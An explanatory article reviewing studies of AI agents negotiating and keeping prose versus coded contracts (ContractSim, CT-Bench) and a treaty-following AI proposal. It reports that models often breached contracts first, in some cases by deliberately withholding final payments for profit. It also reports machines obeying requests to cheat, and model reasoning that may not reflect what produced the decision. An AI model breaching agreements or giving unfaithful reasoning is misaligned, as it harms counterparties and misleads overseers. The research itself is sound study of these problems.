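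### The case for prose

As Sajja and Zimmermann point out, a prose contract can include duties that change over time, terms that depend on events, and promises about quality. Suppose the manager's agent writes: "If the event moves, we will tell you by Monday and you will deliver on the new day at the same price. If you have already bought the fish, we will pay for it." To code this, the agents would have to set up a field for the event date, a record of when the notice arrived, and a way to prove the purchase, even though they will probably never use the clause.

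People can also read those two sentences without learning a programming language, so the manager can check them before her agent signs, the cook can follow them, and a court can apply them. If something unforeseen happens, such as the fish supplier going bankrupt, a reader can still ask what the parties were trying to achieve.

A language model can now do some of that reading. It can act as a parser, translating the contract into formal terms before anyone carries it out, or as a judge, using the original text to rule on events as they happen.

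### Agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* applies this idea to international agreements. It proposes that states design their AI agents to follow instructions loyally but refuse any action that would breach a particular treaty. The agents would interpret the treaty's text themselves.

The proposal responds to a worry about "henchmen", the paper's term for agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to the law. Such an agent might break a treaty without being ordered to, because it expected its government to benefit. Other governments couldn't distinguish this from a deliberate violation, so even a government that meant to keep its word would have trouble convincing them. Officials might also use agents for things their own staff would refuse to do. The paper cites experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they could delegate a task to a machine, and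 machines obeyed requests to cheat much more often than people did. If agents were designed to refuse to violate treaties, states might need fewer of the intrusive inspections that have held back arms control agreements.

Treaties contain a lot of open wording, so the agent needs a way to settle doubtful cases. Suppose two states have promised that their agents won't "interfere with" each other's power grids, and an official asks an agent to map the other state's grid by logging in to a control system. Under one procedure that the paper sketches, the agent would reason in writing before acting:

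1. It notices that the task may conflict with the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant clause and works out the plausible readings. "Interfere" might cover only damage, or it might cover any unauthorised access.
3. If the text doesn't settle the question, the agent may consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty. It then ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with a limit on acceptable legal risk.
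5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for another way to do the task, such as using published maps.

The agent could choose between readings by applying the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The states could instead put special rules of interpretation in the treaty and set up a body to rule on disputes. That seems safer, because two agents could apply the same default rules and still disagree, as lawyers have done for decades over Resolution 242.

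The limit on legal risk matters as much as the choice of reading. If the agent gives the broad reading of "interfere" a 30% chance of being right, it will refuse to log in if the limit is 10% but go ahead if the limit is 40%. A low limit makes the agent obey the strictest plausible reading of every clause, including clauses that diplomats left ambiguous because one side would not have accepted the strict reading. States that wanted to preserve such an ambiguity would have to exempt the clause or set a higher limit for it.

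Reasoning like this before every action would be slow and expensive. The paper suggests that agents could save it for doubtful cases, look up how other agents resolved similar ones, or consult a specialised legal agent.

Current models may not be good enough at the legal reasoning. In one experiment, AI-written briefs entered anonymously in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial contest in international law, earned average to superior scores. Judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the substantive analysis weak. More seriously, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models correctly described the method for identifying a rule of customary international law but didn't follow it in reaching their own answers. Instead, the models did a general literature search, which included reports by non-profit groups. An agent's written reasoning might therefore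 look like a careful application of the treaty even if something else produced the decision. Each state would also have to verify that the other's agents were running with the agreed treaty and would continue to do so.

### A contract as a constraint on behaviour

To test whether agents keep a prose contract, researchers first have to define what keeping it means. Sajja and Zimmermann define a contract by the behaviour it allows. A joint policy π combines both parties' policies, or plans for what to do in every situation. C(τ) equals 1 if a complete course of events τ satisfies the contract, and 0 if it doesn't. The set of joint policies that comply is:

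Π = {π : P(C(τ) = 1 | π) ≥ 1 − ε}

The parties comply with a contract if their plans give at least a 1 − ε chance that everything it requires will happen. The study set ε at 0.05, so the chance had to be at least 95%.

The definition has to allow for some failure, because even a careful caterer's van can break down. Suppose a caterer has to deliver lunch on five Fridays and has an independent 95% chance of succeeding each week. The chance of delivering all five lunches is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which is too low for any available plan to comply. If a contingency clause lets the caterer miss one Friday and refund the money, the chance of satisfying the contract rises to about 98%, and the caterer complies without working any differently.

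Unlike the reward-transfer contracts that researchers have given to learning agents, such a contract does not change the payoffs. A party that breaches it keeps whatever it gains, unless the other side responds or someone enforces the terms.

### Negotiating in ContractSim

ContractSim, the test built on this definition, is also mainly about catering. A customer with 200 dollars wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup over 11 weeks. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients (mozzarella, basil and tomatoes) and cooks in the five even-numbered weeks. Only the caterer can see the ingredient prices and its own stocks.

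The researchers created six environments that differ in how much can go wrong, how much money the caterer starts with, and how highly the customer values the food. Two of them contain no uncertainty. In the two riskiest, prices jump, ingredients spoil, and the caterer may receive as little as half of what it orders, although it pays for the full order.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles in all nine possible pairings. Each pairing negotiated three times in each environment, for a total of 162 negotiations. The agents could write freely for up to 50 rounds, but they had instructions to state every price, quantity and payment in the final contract. A separate copy of Gemini then translated the contract into those numbers, plus any of four clauses it contained:

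- substitution, which lets the caterer replace some dishes with others of equal value
- payment deduction, which lets the customer pay less after a shortfall
- rollover, which lets the caterer make up a shortfall the next time it delivers
- termination, which lets one side stop performing after the other's breach

The agents reached agreement in 159 negotiations. The researchers checked the translations of all the contracts by hand and found no errors. This is encouraging for language models as parsers, though the instruction to state the main terms exactly made the task easier.

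The contracts themselves were less impressive. The researchers calculated each side's expected payoff if each complied for as long as the other did, and found that 84.9% of the contracts left both sides at least as well off as having no deal. In the four less risky environments, all nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the two riskiest, only three pairings did so in one and seven in the other.

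Better deals were available. A simple program that began with a high demand and lowered it as the deadline approached found contracts that benefited both sides, even in the riskiest environments. It had access only to its own side's private information. The language models also passed over good offers. Depending on the model, caterers accepted a worse contract than one the customer had already offered in 13.7% to 31.5% of negotiations. For customers, the range was 0% to 27.8%.

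The agents added contingency clauses only when a prompt suggested it, although such clauses are a large part of the argument for writing contracts in prose. The researchers had calculated that, at the same reliability, the best contracts with contingency clauses could give the parties more than the best contracts without them. When told to consider the risks and add clauses, the agents added more, but their contracts were hardly any more complete or likely to succeed. The agents may not have known which clauses would help, since a clause about allergies, for example, is no use if the caterer's problem is a van that keeps breaking down.

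### How often the agents breached

To test contract performance separately from negotiation, the researchers generated 180 contracts with a search program and wrote them out in standard wording. They then ran 4,860 games in which the models' partners were programs that followed known rules. The cooperative partner kept to the contract until it detected a breach by the other side, and then stopped carrying it out.

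Against this partner, the share of games in which a model committed the first breach ranged from 16% for Gemini as the caterer to 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. For comparison, a program that tried to comply broke its contract in 2.8% of games as the caterer.

Breaching was often profitable. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol ended with food and cash worth 366 dollars on average, compared with 344 for the compliant program. As caterers, Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol made profits of about 54 and 55 dollars, compared with 49 for the compliant program. Gemini made only 41 dollars as a caterer, so it gained nothing overall from being willing to breach.

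The accurate translations were of the 159 negotiated contracts, but the models performed the other 180, so the translations can't show whether ambiguity caused these breaches. The standard wording of those 180 contracts left little to interpret, though. The breach rate also stayed roughly constant as the chance of being able to satisfy the contract rose from 55% to 95%, and as the researchers added contingency clauses. In a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, which relied partly on a language model, 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the caterers' appeared deliberate, so mistakes or bad planning may account for many of the caterers' breaches.

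A party can profit from breaking even a clear contract. In one of the 180 contracts, the caterer must deliver two of each dish in each of the five cooking weeks, at a total price of 180 dollars. The customer pays 62 dollars in week 1 and 68 in week 3, followed by 12, 31, 1 and 6 dollars. After the second payment, the caterer has received 130 dollars for one week's food. Cooking for the other four weeks would bring in only 50 dollars more, while the ingredients would cost 96 dollars at average prices, even if everything arrived and nothing spoiled. A caterer that cared only about profit would therefore stop cooking after the second payment.

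The search program that produced these contracts looked for the highest combined gain and didn't check whether the payment dates gave either side an incentive to breach. If the customer paid for each week's food as it arrived, neither side could gain much more than one week's worth by stopping. Some of the caterers' breaches might therefore be due more to the payment schedule than to the models.

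The instructions also encouraged breaches by making profit or utility the agent's priority. After signing, the parties could not talk, give refunds or renegotiate, and they had no reason to expect to meet again. Most business relationships are more forgiving, but a single online purchase between strangers is fairly similar to this setup. The models behaved similarly when the researchers changed the story from catering to hotel cleaning or AI hosting.

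The models were better at protecting themselves. When the partner never paid or never delivered, they stopped cooperating in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. When Claude played the caterer, it was slow to stop cooperating and lost about 20 dollars on average before it stopped buying ingredients.

### Getting agents to comply

Short additions to the prompt greatly reduced first breaches, to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. One was an instruction to avoid breaching first and to plan ahead so that the agent wouldn't be forced to. Another was a warning that a breach might lose the agent future contracts with the same partner. With both additions, the models earned about as much as the compliant program when they were customers, but much less when they were caterers.

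So the manager could make her agent more honest by adding one sentence to its prompt, but that might cost her money, and the caterer couldn't tell whether she had done it. A prompt would also be a weak basis for a treaty, since a state is unlikely to accept even a 3% chance that the other side's agents will break an important promise.

If the parties expect to deal with each other repeatedly, complying can pay without any special instruction. Let R be what a party gets from one contract if both comply, T what it gets by breaching while the other side complies, and P what it gets if neither complies. Let δ be the value today of a dollar from the next contract. Sajja and Zimmermann show that continued compliance is rational for a party if:

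δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Suppose the manager gains 400 dollars from each monthly order. She could gain 700 once by withholding a payment of 300, but the caterer would then never deal with her again. The threshold is (700 − 400) / (700 − 0), or about 0.43, so she should pay if a dollar from next month's order is worth at least 43 cents to her today. She would easily meet this threshold if she meant to keep ordering, but not if she were about to change jobs. This assumes that both sides always notice a breach and that the orders could continue indefinitely.

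Complying can also be rational in a single deal if each side can see the other's plans before signing. No caterer would work for an agent that planned to withhold all payment, so the agent would do better to plan to pay, provided it could stick to the plan after the food arrived. But this protects the caterer only from large breaches. A caterer that would make a profit of 300 dollars if paid in full still does better by signing, even if it knows that the manager's agent will withhold 100.

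### Code against prose in CT-Bench

In ContractSim, the agents performed only prose contracts, so the study can't show whether coded ones would have worked better. Wyse and colleagues compared the two kinds in CT-Bench, a two-player board game. Each player tries to cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one, and has to give up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green ones. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and one who doesn't gets nothing.

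Players can promise to pay for some of each other's moves, but they can also break these promises when the time comes. The benchmark has 80 boards:

- On 20 independent boards, each player can finish alone.
- On 20 mutually dependent boards, neither can finish alone, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips.

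Before the first move, the players could also negotiate a contract about who would supply the chips for which squares. A coded contract was a structured record of the deal, which both players had to accept. With a prose contract, a language model used the conversation to judge before each move whether the deal covered that move. In both cases, the program then transferred the chip automatically, so a player couldn't go back on the deal.

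The researchers tested six models from 2025, all older than the ones in ContractSim. Each model was prompted to be selfish and played against a copy of itself. The table shows the two players' combined score as a share of the maximum, averaged over all 80 boards.

| Model | No contract | Coded contract | Prose contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
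| Llama Maverick | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Llama Scout | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Coded contracts greatly helped GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had the lowest scores without a contract, but made little difference to the other three models. Prose contracts gave GPT-4.1 and the Qwen models smaller and less certain gains, and clearly hurt Haiku and Maverick. A contract may therefore do little for an agent that already cooperates well, and may hurt it if handled badly.

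The difference was greatest on the mutually dependent boards. Both players finished in 79% of games with a coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a prose contract. On the asymmetric boards, coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's.

What the players bargained over also affected their deals. In another kind of coded contract, they promised each other points for finishing instead of paying for squares. On 39% of the asymmetric boards, only one player was promised any points. When the players negotiated over squares on these boards, they often split the squares evenly.

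### Why the prose contracts did worse

On the mutually dependent boards, coded and prose contracts each covered about 2.6 squares per game. The players needed four between them, so they still had to arrange payment for about 1.4 more by ordinary promises. With coded contracts, they proposed 3.0 such arrangements per game and accepted 1.4, but with prose contracts they proposed only 1.4 and accepted 0.7.

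Wyse and colleagues think the prose contracts discouraged the players from making these extra trades. When a model declined to trade, it gave the contract as a reason in 94% of cases when the contract was in prose and 74% when it was in code, even though the contract was often insufficient. The manager's agent could make a similar mistake if it remembered a long conversation with the caterer and assumed they had settled the drinks.

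This explanation fits the data, but prose itself may not have been the cause. Players with a coded contract saw a summary of the deal, had to confirm it, and could refer to it throughout the game. Someone looking at a list of three squares can easily see that a fourth is missing. Players with a prose contract had to find the final terms in a conversation that might contain several rejected offers and some mistakes.

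The confirmation step may also have filtered out some bad deals. Players accepted a contract in 80% of games with coded contracts and 87% of games with prose ones. An obvious next experiment is to give both players a short prose summary to confirm. If prose contracts then did as well as coded ones, the problem would have been the missing check rather than the language.

Mistakes by the judge are a less likely explanation. The researchers found only three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved. They didn't report how often it wrongly refused a move, which would matter more here because a refusal could leave a player stuck. But wrongful refusals were probably rare, because in a version of the game where players swapped chips directly, players made about 2.6 moves per game under each kind of contract.

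Most of the models played each board only once with each kind of contract, so chance could have affected individual scores. GPT-4.1 played each board five times. With the extra games included, the share of games in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points for prose contracts and by about 3 or less for code, but the ranking of the contract types stayed the same. Prose also did badly in the version with direct swaps, where the combined score on mutually dependent boards was 0.64 with a prose contract and 0.93 with none. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why these prose contracts did badly, but the cause remains uncertain.

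Coded contracts helped less when players could swap chips directly, raising the average combined score only from 0.81 to 0.84. Players in that version didn't have to rely on promises about later moves, so contracts had less to secure.

Contracts helped most when one player was unreliable. In a smaller test on the mutually dependent boards, GPT-4.1 played against Qwen-3-30B. Without a contract, Qwen kept only 6 of its 102 promises when it moved first. When GPT-4.1 moved first, it scored nothing without a contract, about 23 points on average when a prose contract was enforced, and 54 when a coded one was.

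### Wording, enforcement and willingness

The agents in ContractSim had precise contracts but often broke them, because nothing stopped them and their instructions rewarded it. In CT-Bench, a program made the agreed payments itself, so players couldn't withhold them, and selfish players often did better as a result. But the program enforced payments only for the squares in the contract. Where the contract fell short, players still had to be willing to make further trades, and the form of the contract seems to have affected that willingness.

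The two studies share an author, Max Kleiman-Weiner, so they aren't fully independent. Comparing their breach rates would not show how much enforcement matters, because the studies used different models and different games, with different stakes and opportunities to cheat.

Neither study tested open-ended terms, such as "edible" for a lasagne or "best efforts" for a caterer, which are where prose is most attractive. ContractSim required exact prices, quantities and payments, and its parser recognised only four kinds of clause. CT-Bench's contracts were about squares and coloured chips. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether agents would agree about what open-ended terms mean, or whether a language model would judge them fairly.

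The parties can use both forms in one agreement. The manager's agent could write "hot food that the staff will enjoy" in prose and put the 100 meals, the price and the delivery date in a short record that both sides confirm. This would give the prose contract the confirmation step it lacked in CT-Bench, and an escrow program could enforce the record.
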